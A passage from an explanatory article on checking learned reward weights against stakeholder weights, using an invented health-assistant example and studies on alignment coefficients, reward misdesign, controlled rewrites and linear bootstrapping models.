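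Some of this is reasonable, since participants judged single responses and couldn't see the effects of a rule across millions of conversations. But it means public opinion had no fixed weight in the result. OpenAI also didn't ask the participants whether they endorsed the wording of the final proposals. The exercise concentrated on preferences that the crowd shared and left its disagreements for later research. For the health assistant, this approach would mean acting on what clinicians and patients both want from safety and leaving their dispute over brevity unresolved.

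## Measuring how far learned and stakeholder weights agree

This comparison again treats the invented panel of doctors and patients as one person, with swing weights of 0.50 for accuracy, 0.40 for safety and 0.10 for brevity. An evaluator can compare the learned weights with the panel's weights directly, compare how the two sets rank answers, and compare which answers they rank first. All three comparisons are necessary, because very different weights can produce nearly the same ranking, and a nearly correct ranking can still put a bad answer first.

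### Comparing the weights

The learned weights of 0.50, 0.20 and 0.30 apply to one point of each component, while swing weights apply to its whole reference range. Anyone who compares the two sets directly will think that accuracy matches perfectly and safety counts half as much as it should. Putting both on the same ranges changes the result:

| Component | Learned, per point | Learned, range-adjusted | Panel | Range-adjusted ÷ panel |
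|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Safety | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.87 |
| Brevity | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 3.3 |

Accuracy gets about two-thirds of the weight the panel wants, safety is close, and brevity counts over three times too much.

Some of these gaps could come from the way the evaluator questioned the panel. Across the elicitation methods tried earlier, the panel's weights ranged from 0.45 to 0.61 for accuracy, 0.28 to 0.40 for safety and 0.10 to 0.19 for brevity. The learned weights for accuracy and brevity are well outside these ranges, but the learned safety weight is within its range, so there is no good evidence of a mismatch on safety.

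Weights that sum to one have another drawback. Too much weight on brevity lowers the other two, even if the reward balances accuracy against safety exactly as the panel would. Trade-off rates don't have this problem:

| Trade-off | Learned weights | Panel |
|---|---|---|
| Brevity points worth one accuracy point | 1.7 | 8.3 |
| Brevity points worth one safety point | 0.67 | 2.5 |
| Safety points worth one accuracy point | 2.5 | 3.3 |

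Brevity is the main problem, because the trade-off rate between accuracy and brevity is wrong by a factor of five, while the rate between accuracy and safety is wrong by a factor of only 1.3.

An average difference between two sets of weights can hide a large disagreement on one criterion. Gursahaney, Idrisov and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based Thesis Assessment*, asked 84 university supervisors to weight 35 criteria for marking theses, and compared the supervisors' average weights with the default weights in RubiSCoT, an AI marking system. The mean absolute difference was 4.30 percentage points. The largest difference was 16 points, on "Academic Positioning", which RubiSCoT weighted more heavily than the supervisors did.

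The same calculation for the health assistant gives about 15 points, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. The supervisors divided 100% among an average of seven criteria per chapter, so a typical weight was about 14%. The health assistant has only three components, so a typical weight is 33% and differences can be larger. A mean also doesn't show which weight is wrong, so it is better to report the difference for each component.

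### Comparing the rankings

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose a measure of how closely a reward's ranking matches a person's, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A trajectory is the sequence of situations and actions as a system carries out a task. For the health assistant, it can simply be an answer. The evaluator has a stakeholder compare pairs of trajectories, works out which one in each pair gets more reward, and calculates

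coefficient = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X0)(P + Q + Y0))

- P is the number of pairs that the stakeholder and the reward put in the same order.
- Q is the number they put in opposite orders.
- X0 is the number of pairs tied only under the reward.
- Y0 is the number of pairs tied only in the stakeholder's judgment.

The coefficient runs from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement. With 7 agreements, 3 disagreements and no ties, it is (7 − 3)/√(10 × 10) = 0.4. When there are no ties, the coefficient is twice the share of agreements minus one, so 0.4 means 70% agreement. Random guessing would score about zero. If the panel rated two more pairs as equal but the reward differed within each pair, the coefficient would fall to 4/√(10 × 12) = 0.37.

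Calculating the coefficient doesn't require knowing the true reward, and multiplying every weight by the same positive number doesn't change it. Muslimani and colleagues also prove that the harmless shaping rewards described in the matching section don't affect it, as long as both trajectories in a pair start from the same situation. For the health assistant, this means comparing answers to the same question.

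The coefficient's main weakness is that it counts every pair equally. Muslimani and colleagues give the example of a driving reward that gives 10 for a successful trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A car that succeeds on 90% of trips and crashes on 10% earns 9 − 5 = 4 on average, so the reward ranks it above a parked car. A person would probably rather leave the car parked. If so, the reward correctly orders five of the six pairs formed by certain success, the risky car, staying parked and a certain crash, for a coefficient of (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. This is fairly high, even though the reward prefers a car that crashes on 10% of trips to one that stays parked.

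There is no natural threshold for a good coefficient. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) compares rewards learned by five methods with the true rewards in three simulated movement tasks and reports coefficients from −0.01 to 0.88. One method scored 0.81 on one task and 0.15 on another.

*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) counts it as an advantage that the coefficient measures how a reward ranks all trajectories, not just the best ones. This is useful early in training, when a system produces a lot of mediocre work. But a reward can also have a high coefficient because it separates terrible answers from bad ones, which stops mattering once the assistant no longer gives either. The evaluator can check for this by recalculating the coefficient on only pairs of good answers.

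### Two studies with practitioners

Two studies, each with 11 people who work on reinforcement learning, have tested whether the coefficient helps developers choose better rewards.

In the 2025 study, Muslimani and colleagues had participants choose between two reward functions for an agent on a small grid. The agent's goal is to spend as little time hungry as possible, but it can't eat while thirsty. Participants had video clips of 12 trajectories and a ranking of them, which the researchers presented as a domain expert's. With only this information, participants picked the reward that trained better agents in 65% of their choices. This rose to 93% when they could also see each reward's coefficient, and to 95% when the researchers added a plot of the two rankings.

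However, the "expert" was the task's own score. The researchers used that score both to rank the 12 trajectories and to decide which reward had trained the better agents. The study therefore shows that the coefficient helps when the expert's ranking perfectly reflects the goal, but real doctors' rankings won't perfectly reflect it.

Most of the choices were also between a workable reward and a useless one. In 11 of the 12 pairs of reward functions, agents trained with the better one avoided hunger for roughly 30 to 52 of 200 steps, while agents trained with the worse one avoided it for fewer than two. The health assistant's excess weight on brevity is a subtler fault than those that made the worse rewards useless.

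In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) gave participants the harder task of choosing eight reward weights from scratch for Lunar Lander, a simple game in which a spacecraft has to land between two flags. One author acted as the domain expert and picked the better clip in each of 148 pairs, and participants saw 15 of those pairs. Whenever participants changed the weights, they saw the new total reward for each clip, and six of the 11 participants also saw the coefficient.

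Agents trained with those six people's final weights landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other five. The standard errors were 18 and 20 percentage points, and the reported p-value was 0.042. A 20% average over five people can have a standard error that large only if one person's weights worked nearly every time and the other four people's almost never. If one more person in that group had found good weights, the group's average would have been about 40%, and the difference probably wouldn't have been statistically significant.

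Using an author as the expert also makes the setup less realistic. The author mainly wanted the spacecraft to land on the pad, which is also how the study measured success. A panel of doctors and patients would have less consistent aims, and researchers would have no similarly clear outcome against which to check its judgments.

Participants with the coefficient still adjusted their weights 44 times on average, so the researchers also tried fitting the weights automatically. The coefficient is awkward for this because it changes only when a pair switches order. They replaced it with the average over all pairs of

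y · tanh(α(G1 − G2))

Here, y is 1 if the expert chose the first trajectory and −1 otherwise, G1 and G2 are the total rewards, and α sets how sharply the curve rises. As α grows, the average approaches the coefficient. With weights fitted this way to the 148 pairs, the spacecraft landed on the pad 70% of the time, compared with 50% for a standard Bradley–Terry fit, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. With the game's built-in reward, it landed on the pad 100% of the time.

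### Pairs with an obvious answer

A coefficient shows how often a reward disagrees with people, but not how serious the disagreements are. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, address this by comparing two outcomes that hardly anyone would rank differently. In one, a car drives safely until it crashes halfway to its destination. In the other, the car stays parked. Knox and colleagues could calculate the total reward for both outcomes under nine published reward functions, and seven of them gave the crash the higher total.

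They also worked out how much risk each reward function tolerates. This requires finding the probability of success, p, at which setting off is worth exactly as much as staying parked:

value of parking = p × value of success + (1 − p) × value of a crash

With the values from the driving example, 0 = 10p − 50(1 − p), so p = 0.83. The reward favours driving as long as the car crashes on fewer than one trip in six. If every crash happens halfway along a 10 km route, that limit is one crash every 55 km.

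Knox and colleagues roughly estimated that none of the nine reward functions required a car to drive more safely than a drunk 16- or 17-year-old. One of the nine was for a racing game, where crashes don't injure anyone.

Knox and colleagues didn't survey anyone. They assumed that any reasonable stakeholders would rather leave the car parked than have it crash. That assumption seems safe. A better objection is that a heavy crash penalty can teach a system that still drives badly never to leave its parking space, so developers may have kept the penalty low to help it learn. Knox and colleagues reply that the penalty can start low and rise to its true value as the system's driving improves.

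The evaluator could similarly ask the health assistant's doctors how often the assistant could miss a dangerous drug interaction before they would rather it told people to ask a pharmacist. If the doctors say once in 10,000 answers, but answering still earns more reward than referring people to a pharmacist when the assistant misses one in 20, the reward is unacceptable whatever its coefficient.

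### What a wrong choice costs

The assistant gives a patient one answer, so the evaluator also needs to know how much worse the reward's top answer is than the one the stakeholders would pick. Response X from the previous section scores 9 for accuracy, 6 for safety and 4 for brevity, and response Y scores 7, 6 and 8. The learned weights give them these rewards:

- X: 4.5 + 1.2 + 1.2 = 6.9
- Y: 3.5 + 1.2 + 2.4 = 7.1

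Training would therefore favour Y. The panel's weights, counting each score from the bottom of its range, give these values:

- X: 0.50 + 0.20 + 0.02 = 0.72
- Y: 0.17 + 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.47

Choosing Y loses 0.25 on the panel's scale from 0 to 1, which the panel considers as bad as losing 1.5 points of accuracy.

The evaluator can average this loss over a few hundred questions, each with several possible answers. Serious mistakes then raise the average much more than close calls, which add almost nothing. The largest losses are worth reporting too, because the average can be low even when a few answers are very bad. The loss can also differ between groups. With the separate weights from the previous section, clinicians lose 0.36 when the reward picks Y, but patients lose nothing because they prefer Y.

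A loss calculated from the panel's weights will miss anything those weights leave out. For example, both sets of weights score the dangerous answer from the earlier sections slightly higher than the careful one, so the calculated loss is zero, even though the panel would choose the careful answer. People therefore need to choose between the actual answers for at least some questions. The evaluator should also count separately how often an answer that stakeholders would veto scores highest.

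Quite different weights sometimes produce similar results. When Gursahaney and colleagues put the supervisors' weights into RubiSCoT and had it mark 80 theses, its average deviation from the human marks fell only from 11.18% to 10.85%. That was the best of four versions, and the improvement wasn't statistically significant. Two supervisors marking the same thesis differed by 4.44% on average. Most of RubiSCoT's error probably came from how it scored each criterion, which changing the weights can't fix. But the supervisors who gave the weights weren't necessarily those who had marked the theses, so the survey weights may not reflect the priorities behind those marks.

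Results from the racing game Gran Turismo 7 are similar. Muslimani and colleagues used two methods to fit the weight on forward progress to the same 1,429 preferences, and got 7.0 and 0.5. This fourteenfold difference changed the average best lap time by less than 3%, from 271 to 278 seconds. It affected reliability more. Agents trained with the lower weight averaged 11 incomplete laps across 552 cars, compared with about one for the other agents.

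### Why similar rankings can hide different weights

If accuracy, safety and brevity vary independently across the health assistant's answers and are normally distributed with equal spread relative to their reference ranges, the rewards from the learned weights and the values from the panel's weights have a correlation of 0.89. The two sets of weights rank about 85% of randomly chosen pairs in the same order, which gives a Kendall's tau of 0.70. An evaluator who looked only at rankings could easily approve this reward, even though it gives brevity more than three times the panel's weight.

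The psychologist Robyn Dawes made this kind of result famous. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, compared carefully fitted weights with crude ones for predicting things such as students' grades. The table gives the correlation between the predictions and the actual outcomes, with the regression weights tested on cases they hadn't been fitted to:

| Prediction | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression weights |
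|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois students' grades | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty ratings of Oregon students | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |

The random weights had the right signs but were otherwise arbitrary, and they still predicted the faculty ratings about as well as regression did. Regression was clearly better only for the psychiatric diagnoses. Dawes explains the similar results with a borrowed term, "flat maximum", which means that small changes to the best weights hardly alter the predictions.

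He illustrates this with two uncorrelated variables, X and Y, each with a variance of 1. One formula is X + 2Y, which gives Y twice the weight of X, and the other is 2X + Y, which does the reverse. Each formula has a variance of 1 + 4 = 5, and their covariance is 2 + 2 = 4, so their correlation is 4/5 = 0.80.

The correlation between the formulas rises to 0.93 if X and Y have a correlation of 0.5, and falls to 0.50 if they have a correlation of −0.5. Dawes therefore limits his claim to variables that aren't negatively correlated. The health assistant may well violate that condition, because a complete answer takes more words. In the bell-shaped example, a correlation of 0.6 between accuracy and brevity would raise agreement between the learned and panel weights from 85% to 91%, and a correlation of −0.6 would lower it to 79%. So the same reward could pass or fail a test depending on which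 answers the evaluator collected.

Training can also move the assistant towards answers for which the weights matter more. At first, it can shorten its answers by cutting padding, without losing anything useful. Once the padding is gone, it can become briefer only by leaving out something useful, and the brevity weight determines how much it leaves out. A high rate of agreement on answers from before training is therefore weak evidence of agreement on these later choices.

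Easy pairs, such as one-sided pairs that any positive weights rank correctly, also raise agreement. If 40% of the pairs are one-sided and the reward ranks the rest at chance level, it agrees with stakeholders on 40% + 30% = 70% of pairs. The coefficient is then 0.4, as in the example with seven agreements out of ten.

Even perfect agreement leaves the weights uncertain. A theorem in the 2026 paper on the coefficient covers the formula for fitting weights when α is very large and the expert makes no mistakes. In that case, a reward gets the best possible score if and only if it puts every pair in the expert's order. All weights that do this get the same score, however different they are.

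The flat maximum may partly explain why CoVal's core rubrics, with equal weights, matched people's rankings as well as the full version did. Equal weights also did well in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026), which tested a benchmark's official importance weights. The official weights did better than equal weights in four of ten settings, the same in two and worse in four. Weights that a small network learned from preference data beat equal weights in nine of the ten. The official weights may have suffered from the range problem described in the first section, since the paper notes that a weight's effect also depends on how far apart the responses' scores are.

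### Pairs that separate the two sets of weights

The best pairs for testing the learned weights are those that the learned weights and the panel's weights rank in opposite orders. Suppose two answers are equally safe, but one is more accurate and the other is briefer. Under the learned weights, the briefer answer scores higher if it gains more than 1.7 points of brevity for each point of accuracy it loses. Under the panel's weights, it must gain more than 8.3, which is impossible when it loses a full point of accuracy, because brevity has a range of only 5. The two sets of weights will therefore rank a pair in opposite orders when one answer is one point more accurate and the other is three or four points briefer, as with X and Y.

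The evaluator can find such pairs by scoring a large pool of real answers with both sets of weights. It makes sense to drop any pair that either set scores almost equally, because people's choices on close calls are unstable. Stakeholders who took no part in the elicitation then choose between the two answers in each remaining pair.

Suppose they judge 40 of these pairs. If they side with the panel's weights on 32, the learned weights are probably wrong, and if they side with the learned weights on 32, the panel's weights probably are, however carefully the evaluator elicited them. An even split could mean the right weights lie in between, or that stakeholders disagree with each other.

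Comparisons that were not selected to narrow down an evaluator's weights may narrow them very little. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) used up to eight early comparisons from each of 80 evaluators, all between responses that were each better on at least one criterion. The method ruled out weights that contradicted an evaluator's choices, then counted the new cases in which all the remaining weights agreed on the better response. This settled only 110 of 4,847 cases (2.3%) beyond those that needed no weights because one response was at least as good on every criterion.

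To estimate how often the reward goes wrong in ordinary use, the evaluator needs a random sample of pairs as well as the specially chosen ones. A reward that agrees with the panel on 85% of random pairs could agree on almost none of the chosen ones, so the evaluator should report the two agreement rates separately.

### Sample size and the pass mark

Seven agreements out of ten pairs is weak evidence, because the exact (Clopper–Pearson) 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 35% to 93%. The corresponding interval for the coefficient of 0.4 runs from about −0.3 to nearly 0.9. With 140 agreements out of 200, the usual approximation gives an interval for the rate of about 64% to 76%, and the exact method gives almost the same result. Halving that width would take about 800 pairs.

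These intervals assume that the pairs are independent, which they often aren't. Ranking 12 answers produces 66 pairs, but each answer appears in 11 of them, so misjudging one answer can affect all 11. As with the learned weights, the evaluator can get a more accurate interval by resampling whole questions or whole stakeholders.

Muslimani and colleagues checked how many trajectories they needed by calculating coefficients for 54 reward functions in the grid game. The coefficients from 12 trajectories had an average correlation of 0.83 with those from 1,200, and using 25 trajectories raised the average to 0.93. So a small, varied set can sort good rewards from bad ones in a simple game, but these correlations don't show that any single coefficient is accurate.

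The coefficient needed more data in a harder game. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) uses it to discard poor rewards before spending days training agents on them. The coefficient predicted which trained agents would win comparisons clearly better than chance only after about 100 preferences, and the main experiments had collected at most 40. An AI model supplied those preferences, so the number might differ for human judges.

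The evaluator should set the pass mark before seeing the results, because a score such as 70% is easy to justify afterwards. The best guide is how often stakeholders agree with each other on the same pairs. The physicians in ClinAlign agreed with each other about 70% of the time, so failing a medical reward for not reaching 95% would be unreasonable. People who judged the Gran Turismo agents agreed with each other 78.54% of the time, and the Gran Turismo paper treats this as an upper limit for its AI judge. The judge agreed with people 74.14% of the time.

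A learned reward can agree with people more often than they agree with each other. A reward that always matched the majority of ClinAlign's three physicians would have agreed with an individual physician about 85% of the time (the 55.2% of pairs on which they were unanimous, plus two-thirds of the rest). That figure is slightly high because each physician's own vote helped decide the majority, but a reward that only equals the 70% agreement between two physicians may still have plenty of room to improve.

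For the health assistant, the evaluator might write down these pass marks in advance:

- Every range-adjusted learned weight falls within the range that the elicitation methods gave for the panel.
- On random pairs, the reward agrees with doctors at least as often as doctors agree with each other, and likewise for patients.
- The average loss is below 0.05 on the panel's scale, which is worth about 0.3 points of accuracy.
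- No answer that stakeholders would veto comes out on top in 300 urgent questions.

The thresholds are a matter of judgment, and a riskier system would need stricter ones. Even with no failures in 300 questions, the true failure rate could be as high as about 1%. The learned weights fail the first test on accuracy and brevity, but they could well pass the second, since they may agree with the panel's weights on 85% of random pairs. If the interval for an agreement rate includes the pass mark, the result is undecided and the evaluator should collect more pairs.

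## Finding the cause of a mismatch and deciding what to change

On the reference ranges, brevity has 0.33 of the total learned weight but only 0.10 of the panel's. Several faults can produce a gap like this, and some of them aren't in the reward, so lowering the brevity weight immediately may be the wrong fix. Rakow's warning about self-insight studies applies here too, because either method of obtaining the weights could have gone wrong.

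### Seven causes, in the order to test them

| Cause | Sign | Test | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different ranges | The gap shrinks once both sets use the same ranges | Compare trade-off rates, and ask people which range they pictured | Recalculate, and leave the reward alone |
| A component mismeasures its criterion | Its scores don't follow stakeholders' ratings of that criterion | Have stakeholders rate answers on the criterion alone | Repair the scorer and refit |
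| Correlated components | Wide intervals, or weights that jump when a component leaves the model | Vary one component while holding the others fixed | Collect pairs that separate the components |
| Raters differ from the stakeholders | The two groups choose differently between the same answers | Have stakeholders re-judge training pairs | Collect new preferences, or reset the weights |
| Faulty elicitation | Two methods disagree, or people reject what their weights imply | Repeat questions and use a second method | Elicit the weights again |
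| A non-additive criterion | The misfit is concentrated at one end of a scale or in one type of question | Check whether a point is worth the same everywhere | Set a minimum requirement, or use separate weights |
| A real difference of view | The gap survives every other test, and both sides stand by their choices | Show each side the other's reasons | Decide whose view should count |

The checks that take the least effort come first, and the later tests rely on them. For example, the evaluator can learn little about brevity from the panel's choices between training pairs if the brevity scorer measures something else. Fixing the order in advance helps because developers who like their reward will tend to blame the questionnaire. Two causes can also act together, so the evaluator should repeat the comparison after each repair and keep looking for causes if a gap remains.

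Correlated components are easy to miss because the reward can still do well on held-out data. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained a simulated robot to feed a person, using a reward learned from 52,326 comparisons. In most of the training runs, the spoon approached from in front of the face, so it moved further back as it got closer to the mouth. The learned reward scored the better run higher in 97.6% of held-out comparisons, but it also gave higher scores for moving the spoon backwards, even behind the person's head. The held-out runs couldn't reveal this mistake because they contained the same correlation. The robot succeeded in 60% of attempts, compared with 99% for one trained on the true reward.

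### Testing the weight on brevity

For the health assistant, the evaluator can use existing data to rule out different ranges as the cause of the mismatch. The trade-off rates between accuracy and brevity already account for the ranges, and they still differ by a factor of five. The panel might have ignored the ranges when it gave its swing points, but the weights fitted to its choices give a similar rate.

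Next, panel members rate 100 answers on whether they waste the reader's time, and clinicians check the facts in the same answers. Suppose both sets of ratings agree closely with the component scores (these results, like the rest of the example, are invented). Then the scorers are probably sound.

The evaluator now holds accuracy and safety fixed and varies length. Suppose the raters' coefficients were 1.0, 0.4 and 0.6 before they were rescaled to sum to one. If two answers differ only by three points of brevity, z is 0.6 × 3 = 1.8, and the model predicts that raters will choose the shorter one 86% of the time. The panel's coefficient of 0.12 predicts 59%. If the raters chose the shorter one only about half the time, the learned weight on brevity would reflect something else that tends to accompany short answers. Suppose they choose it 84% of the time. Then they do prefer brevity itself, not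 just something correlated with it.

Such pairs are hard to make because a language model that lengthens an answer may also fix its spelling or change its tone. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by rewriting twice. The model lengthens a short answer, then shortens the result, and the evaluator compares the two rewrites, so that both contain the same incidental changes. To test the method, Reber and colleagues added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel. Comparing the originals with single rewrites suggested that the reward model penalized opening vowels, because the rewriting had removed the typos. With double rewrites, the apparent effect stayed near zero.

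The method assumes that the incidental changes are the same in both directions. This is doubtful for length, because lengthening an answer may add a warning and shortening it may remove one. Clinicians should therefore confirm that both versions give the same advice, and the evaluator should run the accuracy and safety scorers on both.

People have to judge the controlled pairs as well, because a reward model's strong preference for a feature isn't necessarily a fault. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used double rewrites to test reward models and AI judges on five features, and collected three human judgments on each of 100 pairs per feature. The reward models favoured answers formatted as lists 89.5% of the time, but people liked the lists too, and the models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of those pairs. They disagreed with it on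 more than half of the pairs for jargon and for vagueness.

To test whether the raters differ from the stakeholders, the panel re-judges 300 randomly chosen training pairs without seeing the raters' choices. The answers, scorers and correlations stay the same, so only the people and their working conditions differ. If the panel's choices also gave brevity a weight of about 0.33, the evaluator would have to suspect the earlier elicitation. Suppose they instead give range-adjusted weights of 0.46 for accuracy, 0.40 for safety and 0.14 for brevity. That brevity weight is close to the panel's earlier weights of 0.10 from swing weighting and 0.11 from the choice experiment, so faulty elicitation is an unlikely cause of the mismatch. Suppose also that the panel's mild preference for shorter answers is equally strong among short and long ones, so there is no sign of a threshold.

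The remaining possible cause is the raters, who may have been in a hurry or may really want short answers. The evaluator brings them back, splits them at random, and gives one half the original time limit and the other half no limit. Suppose the hurried half choose the shorter answer 84% of the time and the unhurried half 63%. With 200 choices in each half, the standard error of this 21-point difference is about 4 points, or somewhat more because each rater makes several choices. Haste then explains most of the excess weight on brevity. If both halves had chosen the shorter answer 84% of the time, the raters would seem to disagree with the panel.

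The analysis so far treats the panel as one person. When the evaluator questioned patients separately, they gave brevity a weight of 0.40, which is much closer to the learned weight than to the panel's. It would be sensible to run the same tests on patients alone before concluding that the learned weight is wrong for them too.

### What bootstrapping research can support

One argument for the learned weights is that people describe their own weights imperfectly, while the learned weights come from thousands of actual choices. Psychologists have also found that a linear model fitted to someone's judgments often predicts outcomes better than that person does. They call replacing the judge with the model "bootstrapping", a term unrelated to the resampling method of the same name.

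Goldberg's *Man Versus Model of Man* (1970) used ratings of 861 psychiatric patients by 29 clinical psychologists. Each clinician saw a patient's scores on a personality test and rated how likely the patient was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. Goldberg fitted a regression to each clinician's ratings, without using the patients' diagnoses, then compared both the ratings and the regression's predictions with those diagnoses. For 86% of the clinicians, the regression's predictions matched the diagnoses better than the clinician's own ratings did, although the average correlation rose only from 0.28 to 0.31.

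Goldberg's explanation is that people get tired or bored and may judge the same case differently on another day. The model keeps their general strategy and drops the random error. His results fit this explanation. The average of all 29 clinicians' ratings had a correlation of 0.35 with the diagnoses, and modelling that average didn't improve the correlation, presumably because averaging had already removed most of the random error.

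Dawes reports a larger gain for students who predicted other students' grades. The students' predictions had an average correlation of 0.33 with the grades, while models of those predictions averaged 0.50. But random weights did just as well, at 0.51. The models seem to have done well because they were consistent, so the result is poor evidence for any particular set of weights.

*The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) later combined results from 52 tasks and found that the models' correlations with the outcome were modestly higher than people's, by 0.07 on average. The gain was 0.12 for novices and 0.03 for experts. It was 0.08 when the outcome was objective, such as a bankruptcy, and 0.03 when it was another person's judgment. Only four tasks used another person's judgment, and the 95% interval for them ran from −0.19 to 0.25, so the data are too imprecise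 to tell whether the models helped on those tasks.

All these studies measure success against a known outcome, such as a patient's diagnosis or a student's grade, so the researcher can check whether the model or the person came closer. No such outcome shows how much a patient ought to care about brevity. Goldberg and Dawes recommend bootstrapping precisely for cases where the outcome isn't available, but their cases still have a fact to get right, such as whether a caller to a suicide prevention centre will attempt suicide. When the panel and a model of the panel disagree about how much accuracy to give up for a shorter answer, there may be no fact that could prove the panel wrong.

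Bootstrapping also removes only random error. Goldberg quotes a warning by Cronbach and Gleser that if judges share a misconception, a model of them will reproduce it. The raters' haste is a shared influence of this kind. Even where bootstrapping works, it supports using a model of the right people, which for the health assistant would be the model fitted to the panel's choices rather than the raters'.

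Some questions about brevity have a factual answer, such as whether patients read long answers to the end. Dawes describes a case in which separating facts from values settled a dispute. In 1974 the Denver police wanted new bullets, and supporters and opponents argued about particular bullets with the help of ballistics experts. The researchers Hammond and Adelman asked policymakers what mattered, and they named stopping an attacker, avoiding serious injury and protecting bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated every bullet on each of these. The policymakers couldn't agree on weights, so Hammond and Adelman used equal ones. They found a bullet that stopped attackers better than the existing one and was less likely to injure people, and the city council accepted it.

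Clinicians and patients could divide the work on the health assistant in the same way. But Denver was lucky that the new bullet was better than the old one in every respect, so the weights didn't affect the comparison.

### Whose weights should count

One argument for using the panel's weights is that the learned weights include the effects of the raters' deadline. Another is that the panel has more authority to decide how much brevity should count for patients. Nobody hired the raters to decide that, whereas the panel includes people who will rely on the advice and doctors who will deal with the results. If the panel members have understood the trade-off, better prediction of the raters' choices isn't a reason to override their view.

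That claim has limits because stakeholders can misunderstand a question or exaggerate. In *Defining Utility Functions for Multi-Stakeholder Self-Adaptive Systems*, Wohlrab and Garlan (2021) warn that people may overrate one quality to offset other people's priorities, and point out that nobody can trade away a safety or security requirement set by law. Sometimes the raters are also stakeholders themselves. If the comparisons had come from patients rating answers to their own questions, without a deadline, the learned weights would be much more credible.

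A reasonable default is to follow the stakeholders on the relative worth of criteria if their answers have passed the elicitation checks, and to question them again if the gap is large. In the example, the learned weight on brevity should change because the tests showed that it resulted from haste. If the gap had remained after every test, the evaluator couldn't have settled it with more statistics. Whoever is accountable for the assistant would have had to decide whose view counts and state that decision openly.

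### Letting people reconsider

Both weightings may need revising. The panel might never have noticed how long a fully accurate answer can be, and the raters' choices might reveal an annoyance the panel overlooked. The evaluator can show panel members the answers each weighting ranks first for the same questions, and the trade-off rates each weighting implies. Panel members can then keep or change their weights.

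Wohlrab and Garlan propose organising this with a method based on the Delphi technique, in which people answer anonymously over several rounds. In the first round, participants explain when a quality matters to them. In the second, they see each other's comments and where their rankings conflict, and can change their answers. In the third, they revise again or explain why they are staying outside the consensus. Wohlrab and Garlan had not tried the method on a real project when they published it, so there is no evidence that it produces better weights.

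The danger is that the exercise steers people towards the existing model, as the displayed medians may have steered the auditors in Pape's workshop. Several precautions would reduce this risk:

- Label the weightings A and B, in random order, without revealing which one is in use.
- Choose the example questions by a rule fixed in advance, so that the developers can't pick flattering ones.
- Collect private answers before any discussion, and don't mention the cost of retraining.
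- Have someone other than the developers run the session.

The evaluator can use a decoy weight to test whether these precautions worked. Half the panel compares the panel's own brevity weight of 0.10 with the learned weight of 0.33, and the other half compares it with an invented weight of 0.02. If each half moves towards the number it saw, people are responding to suggestion and the evaluator should keep the original weights. If people move up towards 0.33 but not down towards 0.02, they have probably learned something from the examples.

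### Comparing the remedies

Resetting the weights is the quickest remedy, and anyone can see what has changed. It works only if the reward has separate components with sound scorers. It also has a trap, because lowering one weight raises the others' shares. To match the panel's trade-off between accuracy and brevity, the developers could cut the brevity weight from 0.30 to 0.06 and leave the rest alone:

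| | Weights per point (accuracy, safety, brevity) | Range-adjusted weights |
|---|---|---|
| Learned | 0.50, 0.20, 0.30 | 0.33, 0.35, 0.33 |
| Only brevity lowered | 0.50, 0.20, 0.06 | 0.44, 0.47, 0.09 |
| All three reset | 0.70, 0.21, 0.08 | 0.50, 0.40, 0.10 |

Safety now has a weight of 0.47, although no elicitation method gave it more than 0.40. The excess weight on brevity had been hiding a smaller imbalance between safety and accuracy. The developers therefore need to reset all three weights, or at least repeat the whole comparison after changing one.

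Even the panel's own weights rank the dangerous answer slightly above the careful one, so resetting the weights can't fix that problem, but a minimum requirement can. For example, any answer that scores below 4 for safety could get a lower reward than every answer that scores 4 or more. Minimum requirements suit vetoes and legal duties, but they give the assistant no reason to improve beyond the minimum, so the safety weight should still apply above it. They also make scoring errors near the minimum much more harmful. Replacing the brevity weight with a length limit would be a poor choice here, since the panel showed no threshold for length.

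Collecting new preference data is the natural fix when the raters were the wrong people or worked under the wrong conditions, and it is often the only fix when the reward model gives a single number. The kind of data matters more than the amount. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves that combining two sources of data narrows down the reward further than either source alone if each can rule out possibilities that the other can't. It adds that most sources from the same environment leave similar things uncertain. For the health assistant, another 10,000 comparisons of ordinary answers would probably help less than a few hundred controlled pairs or some new kinds of question.

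Bharadwaj and colleagues added controlled pairs to the training data of reward models, always marking the answer with the exaggerated feature as worse. Disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, so most of it remained, and performance on RewardBench held up. Marking every longer answer as worse, or every shorter one, would decide in advance whether shorter answers are better, so the panel should label the health assistant's pairs itself.

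Using the panel's elicited weights as a statistical prior and updating them with the training data can produce a narrow interval around a value that neither source supports. Suppose the panel's weight of 0.10 and the learned weight of 0.33 each have a standard error of 0.03. If the errors are normally distributed, the combined estimate is 0.215, with a 95% interval of 0.17 to 0.26. That interval overlaps neither the panel's (0.04 to 0.16) nor the learned weight's (0.27 to 0.39). Four times as many hurried ratings would halve the learned weight's standard error and pull the estimate up to 0.28.

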